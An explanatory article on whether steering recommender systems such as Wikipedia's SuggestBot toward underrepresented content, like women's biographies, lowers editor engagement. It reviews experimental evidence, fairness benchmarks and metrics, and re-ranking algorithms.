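# Does Steering Recommendations Toward Underrepresented Content Reduce Engagement?

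## What task routing is and why fairness might cost engagement

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks items for a person, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that person will respond to. Shops and video apps use recommenders to suggest things to buy or watch. Wikipedia uses them to suggest work, such as adding sources to an article or expanding it. Researchers call this task routing.

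Some operators of recommender systems have changed them to show more underrepresented content. A kind of content is underrepresented when its share of a collection, or of what people are shown, is smaller than a stated benchmark. This can include biographies of women on Wikipedia, pictures of people with darker skin on Pinterest, and work by little-known creators on video apps. The worry is that people will respond to fewer of the recommendations, which would reduce engagement, meaning any measured use of a platform, such as clicks, watch time or edits.

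In April 2023, 19.5% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women, according to *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms* (Houtti, Johnson and colleagues, 2023). Such a shortfall in coverage is called a content gap. Nobody can order Wikipedia's volunteer editors to close it, and improving a suggested article takes much more effort than playing a suggested song. If steering people towards underrepresented content discourages them anywhere, it might well do so on Wikipedia.

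Houtti and colleagues imagine an editor who loves working on biographies. While watching the 2022 World Cup final, he looks up each player's article and edits many of them. What should the software suggest to him next?

### How SuggestBot picks articles

SuggestBot, which Dan Cosley and colleagues introduced in 2007, recommends articles for Wikipedia editors to work on. An editor can request a single list or subscribe to a new one every couple of weeks. Each list has 30 articles and shows each article's daily views, a quality rating and a label for the kind of work it needs. The labels, which other editors assign, include "add sources", "expand", "stub" (a very short article) and "orphan" (an article that no other article links to). One list that Houtti and colleagues reproduce includes squash players, guitar makers and European institutions, which suggests that its recipient had been editing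 articles on those subjects.

The program uses the editor's past edits to build a pool of candidate articles. Three algorithms each contribute more than a thousand articles, ranked by relevance, which is a prediction of how well an item suits a person. In the 2007 design, one algorithm compares the text of articles, another follows the links between them, and the third selects articles edited by people with similar editing histories.

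SuggestBot then cycles through the sets, taking from each the most relevant article that passes its filters, until it has 30. One filter removes articles that the same editor received recently. Another ensures the right mix of work, for instance six articles that need sources. Houtti and colleagues found that these filters rejected 461 candidates, on average, before accepting one.

The World Cup editor's list will probably be mostly articles about men, because all three algorithms lead him to more football. Articles with text similar to his past work are about footballers, the links in those articles lead to teammates and clubs, and people with similar histories are mostly other football fans.

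The usual measure of success is uptake, the share of recommendations that lead to the intended action. For SuggestBot, a recommendation succeeds if the editor makes at least one edit to the article within 30 days. In the last four months of 2021, uptake was 2.0%, so a list of 30 recommendations led to edits on less than one article on average.

The Newcomer Homepage is another place where new editors now see suggested tasks. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) describes it as a landing page that offers new accounts suggested edits, learning materials and a volunteer mentor. The Wikimedia Foundation's Growth team opened the mentoring features to 10% of new accounts on English Wikipedia in March 2022 and to all of them by February 2025. An earlier controlled experiment on the Homepage, with 244,060 newcomers in 27 language editions, found a small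 rise in the share who made a first edit and no effect on whether they stayed.

It is less clear whether SuggestBot itself still runs. Wikipedia's Task Center, a directory of jobs for editors, lists it, and on the user page *User:Nettrom*, the researcher Morten Warncke-Wang mentions running it. But such pages can stay up after a tool stops running, so they don't establish whether the bot was sending lists in late 2026. It was sending them at the end of 2022, when Houtti and colleagues finished an experiment on it.

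### The case for expecting a cost

The simplest argument for a cost needs no data. Write *p* for the predicted chance that an editor will edit a given article. The predicted number of successes from a list is the sum of *p* over its 30 articles. Suppose the software has already found the list with the largest possible sum, and someone now adds a requirement, such as ten biographies of women. The lists that meet the requirement are a subset of the lists that were available before, and the largest sum in a subset cannot exceed the largest sum in the whole:

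max (lists that meet the requirement) ≤ max (all lists)

Predicted uptake therefore falls, or stays the same if one of the best lists already meets the requirement.

As an invented example, suppose the World Cup editor's 30 best articles each have a 3% predicted chance of success, for a total of 0.9 expected successes. Replacing ten of them with women's biographies that each have a 2% predicted chance lowers the total to 20 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.8, a predicted loss of about 11%. The loss would be larger if relevance fell steeply further down the pool, and close to zero if the pool held many women's biographies that scored nearly as well.

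This argument applies to any requirement placed on the list, not just one about women or fairness. Requiring ten titles to begin with the letter B would have the same effect. So does SuggestBot's rule about the mix of work, which makes the program search hundreds of places down its candidate sets for the right label. Its designers accepted some loss of relevance to get a varied list. The argument still holds for a further requirement, but the starting list was already less relevant than it could have been.

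*SuggestBot: Using Intelligent Task Routing to Help People Find Work in Wikipedia* (Cosley et al., 2007) compared suggestions based on editors' histories with articles picked at random. The personalised suggestions led to roughly four times as much editing, so making suggestions less personalised could lose some of that uptake.

In *Growing Wikipedia Across Languages via Recommendation*, Wulczyn, West and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test with a harder task. They wanted French editors to create articles that existed in English but not in French. They took the 300,000 missing articles they expected to draw the most readers and randomly divided them into three groups with equal expected readership. They also found 12,040 people who had edited French Wikipedia in the past year and showed signs of knowing English, and randomly split them in half. On June 25, 2015, they emailed everyone in both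 halves suggestions for five articles, each with a link to a translation tool.

For half of the editors, the researchers chose the five articles based on the editor's past edits. They used each article's text to score it on 400 topics, averaged the scores of the articles the editor had worked on, and picked missing articles with similar scores. The other half received articles chosen at random.

| Outcome | Personalised | Random |
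|---|---|---|
| Editors contacted | 6,011 | 6,029 |
| Started a suggested article | 258 (4.3%) | 145 (2.4%) |
| Published one | 137 (2.3%) | 69 (1.1%) |

Personalising the suggestions roughly doubled both rates. Wulczyn and colleagues also checked whether the personalised half had simply received more important articles, but found almost no difference in predicted readership.

These effects are large enough to matter to anyone who plans to trade relevance for something else. But a random article is about the worst substitute a recommender could offer, and nobody proposes to fill a fairness quota that way. The sensible method is to pick the most relevant articles from the underrepresented group, so the fourfold figure is more useful as a rough ceiling on the loss. If random articles took 9 of the 30 places on a SuggestBot list, and each had a quarter of the normal chance of success, the list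 would lose 9/30 × 3/4 of its uptake, or 22.5%. A woman footballer's biography should reduce uptake of the World Cup editor's list much less than an article on a chemical compound would.

That sum assumes that people treat the other 21 suggestions as before, but someone who receives a few lists full of unwanted work might stop opening them, or stop editing. *Misalignment Between Supply and Demand of Quality Content in Peer Production Communities*, a 2015 paper by Warncke-Wang, Ranjan and colleagues, raised this possibility. It compared articles' quality with their readership in four language editions of Wikipedia, and found that well over a billion monthly views of the English edition went to articles that would be much better if editors' effort followed readers' demand. But the paper warned that "simplistic attempts" to force volunteers onto topics in high demand "may just cause them to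 leave or reduce their participation".

This warning is only limited evidence against fairness measures, because Warncke-Wang and colleagues raised it as a caution in their paper's discussion and ran no experiment to test it. It also concerns articles in high demand, which are a different set from articles on underrepresented subjects. They went on to propose a version of SuggestBot that would favour popular articles of poor quality, so they did not object to steering itself. A later study, *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods*, found that contributors to English Wikipedia drift towards such articles over time, which suggests that their tastes are less fixed than the warning implies.

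### What the predictions leave out

The subset argument is valid, but it is only about *predicted* uptake. Extending it to real edits requires assuming that the predictions are right, or at least no more wrong about women's biographies than about men's. There is a specific reason to doubt that assumption.

Before someone edits an article, two things have to happen. The person must come across it, and must then be willing to work on it. An edit history records only the cases where both happened, so the chance that an article turns up in the history is

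chance of finding it × chance of editing it once found

Recommendations find articles for editors, so uptake depends on how likely editors are to work on an article once they see it. Past edits alone do not show that likelihood.

Suppose an editor comes across 90 biographies of men and 10 of women in a year, and edits one in ten of each. The editing history will contain nine biographies of men and one of a woman. Software that treats this history as a measure of preference will infer that the editor strongly prefers to write about men, even though the editor was equally likely to edit a biography of either. The World Cup editor is a more extreme case. No women played in the match he watched, so he edited no women's biographies that evening. Houtti and colleagues suppose that he would gladly work on any biography he encountered. If so, the software underestimates his response to women's biographies,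 and a rule that puts more of them on his list could lower predicted uptake while leaving actual uptake unchanged or even raising it.

Researchers have found that editors write about what is close to them. Hecht and Gergle (2009) named this tendency self-focus bias in *Measuring Self-Focus Bias in Community-Maintained Knowledge Repositories*. It occurs when contributors record what is important and correct to them and to many of their fellow contributors, but not to the contributors of similar collections. They looked for it in 15 language editions of Wikipedia by counting the links to articles about places in each country.

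In the English edition, places in the United States received 1,366,261 links. France, the highest-ranked country where English is not the main language, received 189,698, about a seventh as many. In the French edition, France came first with 489,999 links, followed by Italy with 116,544. Hecht and Gergle found strong self-focus in twelve of the fifteen editions and a milder form in the other three, although all of them set out to describe the same world.

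Link counts can't show whether French editors write little about Ohio because they never come across it or because they don't care about it. The definition refers to what is important to contributors, which fits indifference at least as well as ignorance. The difference is crucial for a recommender because showing people an article only addresses ignorance.

Some direct evidence supports the ignorance explanation. In a 2022 study of editors' discussions, Houtti and colleagues found that editors considered balance, including by gender and geography, essential when prioritizing articles. Yet the same editors drew up priority lists that were not balanced. One was surprised that the article on menstruation was missing and added that, as one of the male majority, "I wouldn't have even thought to add it". This editor does not sound averse to the article. However, what people endorse in a discussion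 can differ from what they do in their free time, and Houtti and colleagues call their own interpretation speculation.

Both sides also cite Oded Nov's 2007 survey of why people edit Wikipedia. Fun was the top motive, followed by agreement with ideals such as free information. Those who expect engagement to fall emphasize fun and argue that volunteers will leave without it. Houtti and colleagues emphasize the ideals and suggest that lists matching editors' values might lead to more editing. The survey doesn't show which side is right, because Nov did not ask how changing the list would affect either motive.

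The French experiment is more helpful. Of the important missing articles that Wulczyn and colleagues suggested to nobody, 0.32% were created within a month, compared with 0.59% of those they suggested to randomly chosen editors. Suggesting articles without regard to editors' interests was therefore associated with nearly twice the rate of creation. Part of that increase must come from the reminder to contribute and the convenient translation link, and the experiment does not separate these from the effect of editors discovering the missing article.

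However, people in both emailed groups were given articles and didn't have to find them. The group with personalised suggestions still did about twice as much as the other. Past edits must therefore partly reflect what people are willing or able to do, and not only which articles they happened to find.

This leaves only a narrower form of the argument from discovery. An editor's history may be a good guide to which subjects he prefers but a poor guide to whether he prefers to write about men or women within them. The World Cup editor probably does prefer football to chemistry, but his apparent preference for men may only reflect what was on television. Testing this would require showing editors like him women's biographies, alongside other articles equally far from their past work, and counting the edits. Houtti and colleagues did roughly this with SuggestBot in the autumn of 2022.

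## Deciding what is underrepresented and how much of it to show

Houtti and colleagues chose three groups of underrepresented articles for SuggestBot to show editors more often: biographies of women, articles about the Global South (roughly, developing countries) and articles on important topics. They chose gender and geography partly because existing data made both easy to identify. Wikipedia's community has no agreed list of important topics, so the researchers used 11 WikiProjects, which are groups of editors who look after a subject. All 11, including Medicine, Agriculture and Human rights, relate to the United Nations' development goals.

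*Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to build systems that find articles for Wikipedia editors to work on. Its organisers considered nine attributes, including a subject's gender and occupation, an article's popularity and the first letter of its title. They included the letter because editors often work through articles alphabetically, so those late in the alphabet get less attention. Crossing all nine attributes produced more than 11 million combinations. No list of 30 articles can represent them all, so an operator has to pick a few and can't do so from data alone.

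### One list against several benchmarks

Suppose the World Cup editor receives a list of ten biographies, the first seven about men and the last three about women. Women have 30% of the places, and whether that is enough depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share it sets for women | Does 30% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in proportion to merit (invented pool, explained below) | 14% | Yes |
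| Share of existing biographies | 19.5% | Yes |
| Reader demand | 32% | No, narrowly |
| Average of existing share and equality | 35% | No |
| Share of the world's people | About 50% | No |
| Equal exposure for women and men | 50% | No |

Women's share of existing biographies is the easiest benchmark to calculate, but a system can meet it by reproducing the gap it was supposed to reduce. Women were the subjects of 22.3% of the biographies SuggestBot recommended in the last four months of 2020, and 23.0% in the same months of 2021. Both figures are above the 19.5% benchmark, so by this standard the unmodified software was already recommending enough biographies of women.

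The figure for reader demand comes from *We Need a Woman in Music* (Houtti, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), which ranked articles by a year of page views. Women were the subjects of 32% of the biographies in the top 50,000. The Global South had a much smaller share. Among articles ranked 101 to 1,000 that concerned only the Global North or only the Global South, 9.6% were about the South. An operator who used reader demand to help one group could therefore harm another. Page views are also a rough guide to what readers need, because search engines and Wikipedia's front page influence them, and someone who opens an article out of boredom may not care much about its quality.

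Equal exposure and population share are nearly the same for gender, but they can differ widely for geography. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier edition of the contest, which sorted places into seven regions, including Antarctica. Equal exposure for each region would give Antarctica a seventh of the recommendations, while population share would give it almost none. "Equal exposure" can also mean equal exposure for each *article*, in which case women's biographies would get 19.5% again.

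Exposure in proportion to merit usually means in proportion to relevance. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, give the standard condition:

average exposure of group A ÷ average relevance of group A = average exposure of group B ÷ average relevance of group B

A merit benchmark allocates exposure in proportion to predicted relevance, so any bias in the predictions carries over to the benchmark. Suppose a candidate pool has 20 biographies of women, each with a 2% predicted chance of an edit, and 80 of men, each with a 3% chance. The women's biographies should then get (20 × 2) ÷ (20 × 2 + 80 × 3), or about 14%, of the exposure. But these predictions come from editing histories, which may understate how willing editors are to work on women's biographies. If the true chance were 3% for both groups, the women's share should be 20%.

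Ekstrand and colleagues wanted neither to reward existing bias nor to ignore real differences in relevance between groups. They found no good data on what the shares would be in a world without bias, so they compromised:

target = ½ × (share among relevant articles + share under equality or world population)

Averaging 19.5% and 50% with equal weights gives a target of about 35%. The equal weights are a convention, and another operator could defend different ones. Some targets also cannot be met. If a topic has 1,000 relevant biographies and only 40 are about women, the formula sets a target of 27%. The contest asked for rankings of 500 articles and weighted exposure by position, so even if all 40 came first, they would receive only about 17% of the exposure.

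During the SuggestBot experiment, women were 41.7% of recommended biographies, which is above every benchmark in the table except the two at 50%. This share resulted from how often Houtti and colleagues had the software look for a woman's biography. It counts only biographies, so if a list of 30 articles included two biographies, one of them about a woman, the share would be 50%.

### Priorities based on readers' demand

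A rival approach ignores groups and looks for articles that are worse than their readership warrants. Researchers call such an article underproduced. *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods* measures this by ranking all articles twice, once by quality and once by views, with the highest numbers going to the best and the most viewed:

underproduction = −ln (quality rank ÷ popularity rank)

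A score of zero means that quality matches demand, and a positive score means that the article is underproduced.

Two hypothetical biographies, one of a pop singer and one of a little-known woman chemist, both rank 2 millionth for quality. If the singer's ranks 5 millionth for popularity, its score is −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. If the chemist's ranks 500,000th, its score is −ln 4, or about −1.4. Editors using this formula would be sent to the singer's biography, and the chemist's would be classed as overproduced, although the two articles are equally poor.

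The two approaches sometimes agree, since LGBT topics are among the most underproduced on English Wikipedia. But so are pop music, comedy and science fiction, which few people would call underrepresented. Contributors with accounts become more likely to choose underproduced articles after about 150 edits.

Wikipedia has no prices to bring quality in line with demand, so nobody expects the two to match exactly. *Underproduction* (2021), which applies the same comparison to open-source software, uses perfect alignment only as a baseline for finding gaps. A 50% target for women can likewise show where coverage falls short without implying that every list should reach it.

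My own preference would not settle which approach is right, and neither would a formula, because the approaches serve different people.

 Ranking by demand serves the people who already read Wikipedia, while group targets serve subjects that those readers seldom look up.

### What editors asked for and what they chose

An operator could instead ask the community what matters. Houtti and colleagues' 2022 study examined Vital Articles, a project in which editors agree on lists of the articles most worth improving, from a top 10 to a top 50,000. The researchers sorted 300 statements from the project's discussions. Some were about a topic's own importance, such as its role in history or daily life, while others were about the list as a whole, including its balance by gender and geography. For example, when someone proposed adding Michael Jackson to the top thousand, another editor preferred Édith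 Piaf because "we need a woman in music more than two male pop singers".

Women were the subjects of 16.5% of the biographies in the lists that came out of these discussions, and of 8.9% of those in the top thousand. Their share on Wikipedia as a whole was 18.5% at the time. Houtti and colleagues projected what would happen if editors spent five years raising articles to Wikipedia's highest quality grade. Working in the order of the lists would lower women's share of the biographies with that grade from 15.4% to 14.7%, while working in order of page views would raise it to 21.4%.

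One explanation for the gender imbalance is that only 7.1% of the participants who stated a gender were women, and an article enters the lists only if someone thinks of it and argues for it. But Wikipedia's editors also live mostly in richer countries, and the lists still represented the Global South better than any of the three automatic rankings in the study. Houtti and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the project favours topics of lasting significance, and while power has moved between regions over the centuries, men have held most of it nearly everywhere. If that is right, part of the imbalance comes from a standard that editors chose, and showing them more women's biographies would not remove that part.

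The discussions therefore support a change of direction, but they do not establish what percentage of recommendations should be underrepresented content. An operator who copied the editors' lists would widen the gender gap that the editors wanted to narrow.

### Measuring a list

Once there is a target, the operator needs a way to check lists against it. The table shows the common measures for the World Cup editor's ten biographies, and for the same ten with the three women moved to the top.

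| Measure | Women in places 8–10 | Women in places 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the top 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Women's share of the top 5 | 0% | 60% |
| Women's share of position-weighted exposure | 20% | 47% |
| Skew for women against a 50% target | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Contains both women and men | Yes | Yes |

A group's share of the top *k* counts every place equally, and it can change completely with the choice of *k*. Position-weighted exposure gives higher places more weight because people pay more attention to the top of a list. A common weight for place *r* is 1 ÷ log₂(*r* + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. The weights of the first ten places add up to 4.54, and places 8 to 10 contribute 0.91 of that, or 20%.

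These weights are assumptions about attention, and they may not suit SuggestBot, which groups its list by the kind of work needed. An editor who likes adding sources might go straight to the group of articles that need them, wherever it appears in the list.

Skew compares a group's share with its target. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, define it as

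skew = ln (share in the top *k* ÷ target share)

Zero means the list is on target, and a negative value means the group has too few places. In the example, the group's 30% share gives ln (0.3 ÷ 0.5) = −0.51 against a 50% target but +0.43 against its 19.5% share of existing biographies, so the sign depends on the target chosen. Geyik and colleagues, who worked on candidate search at LinkedIn, note that a target may come from a population, a law or a voluntary commitment. Their worked example prints ln 0.5 as −0.3, but it should be −0.69.

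Shannon entropy measures how evenly a list is spread across groups. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the list. With two groups, it ranges from 0, when one group has every place, to 1 bit, when they split the places equally. It doesn't show which group is underrepresented, because a list of seven men and three women scores the same 0.88 bits as a list of three men and seven women. It is also highest when the shares are equal, even if the operator has chosen a different target.

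The last measure is the share of lists that contain every group. A list passes even if its only woman is in tenth place, and the example would fail if non-binary people were added as a required group. Lists can also fail by chance. If software drew lists of ten biographies at random from a collection in which 19.5% were about women, about 11% of the lists would contain no women.

It often makes more sense to measure shares across many lists than within one. Houtti and colleagues point out that recommending only military history to one enthusiast does little harm, but recommending only that to everyone would distort the encyclopedia. One task in Ekstrand and colleagues' contest required 100 rankings per search and averaged exposure across them, because a single ranking can put only one article first.

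### Inequality within groups and differences in need

A group can meet its exposure target even if one member receives all the exposure. Suppose two biographies of women receive 10 and 0 units of exposure, and two of men receive 5 each. Both groups receive 10 units in total, which meets a target of equal exposure, but one of the women's biographies is never shown.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, address this with the generalized entropy index. They apply it to providers, such as the sellers or creators who supply items, but it works for articles too. For *M* items with exposures *e* and average exposure *ē*, the index is

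GEI(α) = 1 ÷ [*M*α(α − 1)] × Σ [(*e* ÷ *ē*)^α − 1]

Separate formulas cover α = 0 and α = 1. Low values of α give more weight to items with little exposure, and high values to items with a lot. At α = 1, the index ranks distributions over a fixed number of items the same way Shannon entropy does. In the example, GEI(2) is ⅛ × (3 − 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.25. The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Here, inequality between groups is zero and inequality within them is 0.25, all of it among the women.

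The choice of α can change which method looks fairest. On data from a beer-review site, Li and colleagues compared four methods that re-rank finished recommendations. With one of the underlying recommenders, FairRec had the lowest inequality at α = 0 and 0.5, ElasticRank at α = 1, and PMMF at α = 2. An operator should therefore decide whether neglect or dominance is the greater concern before comparing methods.

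At α = 0, the formula takes a logarithm that is undefined for a provider with no exposure, so the researchers add a tiny amount to every score. The result then depends heavily on the size of that amount and on how many providers received no exposure.

Tu and colleagues question whether exposure is the right thing to share out. A new brand may want to be seen, while an established one may care only about sales. They therefore calculate what a provider gains from each item shown:

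gain = chance the user looks at it × (relevance × value of a sale + value of being seen)

On this view, a ranking is fair if each provider gains in proportion to its needs. The operator has to know those needs. So far, the evidence for the approach comes from simulations.

The idea applies to Wikipedia, where appearing on a list doesn't improve an article unless someone edits it. Suppose the goal is equal numbers of edits to women's and men's biographies, and each listed biography has a 2% chance of being edited if it is about a woman and 3% if it is about a man. Women's biographies then need 60% of the places, because 0.6 × 2% equals 0.4 × 3%. A merit benchmark would instead give the group with lower scores *less* exposure per article.

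### Labels and broad categories

All these measures require data on which group each article belongs to. SuggestBot's labels for gender and place came from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Ekstrand and colleagues report that Wikidata records a gender for 99.98% of the people with Wikipedia biographies, but a country of citizenship for only 74% of the people it covers. They could not easily tell whether the gaps were random.

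If some groups are less likely to be labelled than others, the measured shares will be wrong. For example, 300 of 1,000 people might be from the Global South, with country labels for 60% of them and 80% of the rest. Overall coverage would be 74%, but the Global South would make up 180 of the 740 labelled people, or 24% instead of 30%. A filter for people from the Global South would also miss the 120 who have no label.

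A complete set of labels can still contain errors or use categories that are too crude. *Filling in the Blanks* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata and found that studies typically treat gender as either male or female. Such studies cannot show how well Wikidata covers people of other genders.

Broad categories can also hide who benefits. In the SuggestBot experiment, about 20% of the edited recommendations concerning the Global South were about India. That share is too large if every country should be represented equally, but about right if representation should follow population, since India has roughly a fifth of the Global South's people. Because the figure covers only recommendations that were edited, we can't tell from it whether the software recommended articles about India often or editors preferred them.

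The problem is harder for transgender and non-binary people, who were the subjects of 0.082% of English Wikipedia's biographies, or about one in 1,200, according to Houtti and colleagues' 2022 study. A target based on that share would put one such biography in about every 40 SuggestBot lists, even if the lists contained only biographies. In the experiment, Houtti and colleagues combined this group with women, so the software could satisfy its gender filter without choosing any biographies of transgender or non-binary people.

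It recommended 56 of these biographies, and none of the recommendations led to an edit. This is only weak evidence that editors avoid them, because overall uptake was just 1.5%. If each recommendation had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes would be 56 × 0.015 = 0.84, and the probability of none would be 0.985⁵⁶, or about 43%. The 95% confidence interval for the true uptake runs from 0 to about 6.4%, so the result is compatible with both complete avoidance and uptake four times the average.

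The experiment would have needed about 200 such recommendations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success if uptake were normal. Measuring a difference from other biographies would take many more, and the software would have to search for this group separately to find that many.

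## Choosing how to change the recommendations

Most methods for showing more underrepresented content use re-ranking, which leaves the relevance predictions alone and changes the order or selection of items afterwards. Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking at LinkedIn because the same re-ranker works with any prediction model. They also chose it because other rules that run after scoring, such as hiding candidates who already work for the recruiter's company, could undo a correction made earlier.

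Suppose the World Cup editor's list has only five places, and his candidate pool holds seven biographies with these predicted chances of an edit:

| Subject | Predicted uptake |
|---|---|
| Men | 2.0%, 1.9%, 1.8%, 1.7%, 1.6% |
| Women | 1.5%, 1.4% |

Ranking by relevance fills the list with the five men. Their scores add up to 9.0, or nine expected edits per hundred such lists.

### Reserved places and bonuses

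The simplest change is an eligibility filter on some of the places. The software fills the first three places as usual, then fills the last two with the next articles in the pool that are about women. The list becomes 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.4, for a total of 8.6, so predicted uptake falls by 4.4%. The SuggestBot experiment used a similar filter.

A filter guarantees the group its places as long as the pool contains enough candidates, however poor they are. If the two women's biographies scored 0.8% and 0.5%, the same rule would produce a total of 7.0, a loss of 22%. A filter can also give the group more places than intended. If women already held two of the first three places on relevance alone, reserving the last two would give them four out of five. An operator who only wants a minimum of two can avoid this by having the software count first and apply the filter only if the list falls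 short.

The alternative is to add a fixed bonus to the relevance score of every underrepresented article and then rank as usual:

adjusted score = relevance + bonus

In the example, a bonus above 0.1 points lifts the first woman's biography, at 1.5%, over the man's at 1.6%. The second woman's biography then has to beat the man's at 1.7%, which takes a bonus above 0.3 points. If the women's biographies had the lower scores of 0.8% and 0.5%, the bonus would have to exceed 0.8 points to bring in one and 1.2 points to bring in both.

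A bonus limits the predicted loss, because an underrepresented article can displace a higher-scoring one only if their scores differ by no more than the bonus. The total predicted loss therefore never exceeds the bonus multiplied by the number of underrepresented articles it adds. But a bonus doesn't guarantee any particular share of underrepresented articles. A bonus of 0.2 adds one woman's biography with the first set of scores and none with the second. The share can also change while the bonus stays the same. If an update to the prediction model halved every score in the first set, the gaps would halve too, and the same bonus would add both biographies.

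A filter fixes the share of underrepresented content but lets the loss in predicted engagement vary, while a bonus limits the loss from each replacement and lets the share vary. The choice matters most when editors' pools differ. Suppose one editor's pool has two women's biographies with predicted engagement of 1.5% and 1.4%, and another's has two at 0.8% and 0.5%. Requiring one on each list lowers predicted engagement by 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 points. A bonus slightly above 0.3 points puts two on the first editor's list and none on the second's, for a loss of 0.4 points. Both methods place two biographies, and the bonus loses less than half as much engagement. But leaving the second editor with none is acceptable only if the target applies to all lists together rather than to each one.

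### Minimum counts at every position

Reserving the last places puts the underrepresented articles where people are least likely to look. Geyik and colleagues wanted the balance to hold all the way down the list. For a group with target share *p*, they require that in the first *k* places, for every *k*,

⌊*pk*⌋ ≤ number of items from the group ≤ ⌈*pk*⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. With a 40% target for women, the minimum is zero in the first two places, one by the third place and two by the fifth.

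Their simplest algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. At each place, it checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. In the example, the men's biographies at 2.0% and 1.9% take the first two places. Women would then fall below their minimum, so the woman's biography at 1.5% goes third. The man's biography at 1.8% goes fourth, and the woman's biography at 1.4% goes fifth because women would again fall below their minimum.

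DetGreedy fills each place without considering later ones, so with four or more groups it can reach a place where it can't meet every group's minimum. Suppose four groups have targets of 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%, and the highest-scoring items all belong to the 40% and 10% groups. DetGreedy can fill the first three places from those two groups without breaking a rule. At the fourth place, both 25% groups are due their first item, but the place can hold only one item.

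When no group immediately needs another candidate to meet its minimum, a variant called DetCons chooses from the group that will need one soonest. Another variant, DetRelaxed, does the same but rounds the place at which each group will next need a candidate up to a whole number, and breaks the resulting ties by score. A fourth algorithm, DetConstSort, adds candidates as their groups need them, then moves each one up past lower-scoring candidates already placed, provided that none of those drops below the last place at which it satisfies its own group's minimum.

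All of these algorithms choose the same five biographies in the example, so the unweighted total is 8.6 for each. The order matters if higher places get more attention. The table uses the usual logarithmic weights for position, and W marks the biographies of women.

| Method | Order | Women's share of exposure | Loss in weighted uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 | 0% | – |
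| Last two places reserved | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.5 W, 1.4 W | 28% | 3.0% |
| DetGreedy, DetConstSort | 2.0, 1.9, 1.5 W, 1.8, 1.4 W | 30% | 3.4% |
| DetRelaxed | 2.0, 1.5 W, 1.9, 1.8, 1.4 W | 35% | 4.3% |

Geyik and colleagues proved that DetConstSort always meets the minimums, and that the other three algorithms do so with up to three groups. They also ran a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. DetCons and DetRelaxed never missed a minimum, although nobody has proved that they always meet them with four or more groups. DetGreedy missed some with four or more groups but kept the most relevance. LinkedIn deployed it for gender, which involved few groups.

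These simulations are weak evidence of how much is lost by making recommendations fairer, because they drew every group's scores from the same distribution. Each group therefore had about as many strong candidates as any other, which is when the loss is smallest. The algorithms also assume that no group runs out of candidates. If one does, the software has to use candidates from another group, and the guarantee no longer holds.

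### Setting exposure across many lists

A list can only hold whole articles. An operator who wants women to have 30% of five places needs one and a half biographies per list, so some lists must have one and others two. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, handle this by choosing probabilities instead of a single ranking. Let *P*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that item *i* appears in place *j*, *u*(*i*) the item's relevance and *v*(*j*) the attention that the place receives. Their method finds the probabilities that maximise

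Σ *u*(*i*) × *P*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*), summed over all items and places

subject to three conditions: the probabilities for each place add up to 1, so do those for each item, and exposure meets the fairness rule. Equal average exposure for two groups is one such rule, and exposure in proportion to relevance is another. The objective and the conditions are all linear, so standard software can solve the problem exactly.

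Singh and Joachims's method ranks every candidate. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends it to short lists, which leave out most candidates. For a 30% target in the five-place example, with every place counted equally, the best solution puts one woman's biography on half the lists, for a total of 8.9, and two on the other half, for a total of 8.6. The average total is 8.75, a loss of 2.8%.

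The software then has to turn the probabilities into lists it can show. It uses the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition to split the table of probabilities for *N* items into at most (*N* − 1)² + 1 ordinary rankings, each with a weight. For each visitor, it draws one ranking at random according to the weights.

The fairness rule therefore holds on average but can fail for any one person. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same results. This avoids confusing people, but someone who gets an unbalanced ranking will see it again each time they repeat the search.

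Sometimes no ranking can meet an exposure requirement. For example, a rule might require that three men and three women applying for a job get exposure in proportion to their relevance. With logarithmic weights, the men get only 1.82 times the women's exposure even if all three are ranked on top. If the men are on average twice as relevant, no ranking of the six can satisfy the rule. Singh and Joachims point out that adding more candidates can make the rule feasible again.

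The other obstacle is the size of the problem. SuggestBot has more than 3,000 candidates for 30 places, so the method would have to set over 90,000 probabilities for each editor. Tu and colleagues say the computing time this requires makes such methods difficult to use on large collections.

### Prices that change with each visitor

A live service has a further problem, which is that it must answer each visitor without knowing who will come next. Many recent methods keep a running price for each group or provider and subtract it from the relevance score:

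adjusted score = relevance − current price

A negative price is a bonus. A group's price drops when the group falls behind its target and rises when the group gets ahead. In the five-place example, the women's price might move between −0.2, which brings in one biography, and −0.35, which brings in both. Over many visitors, this could produce the same 30% average as the table of probabilities without solving a large problem.

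Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Attention Market* that, for a broad class of fairness penalties, maximising relevance minus the penalty is equivalent to ranking by relevance minus a suitably chosen amount for each group. The fixed bonus is the case in which this amount never changes.

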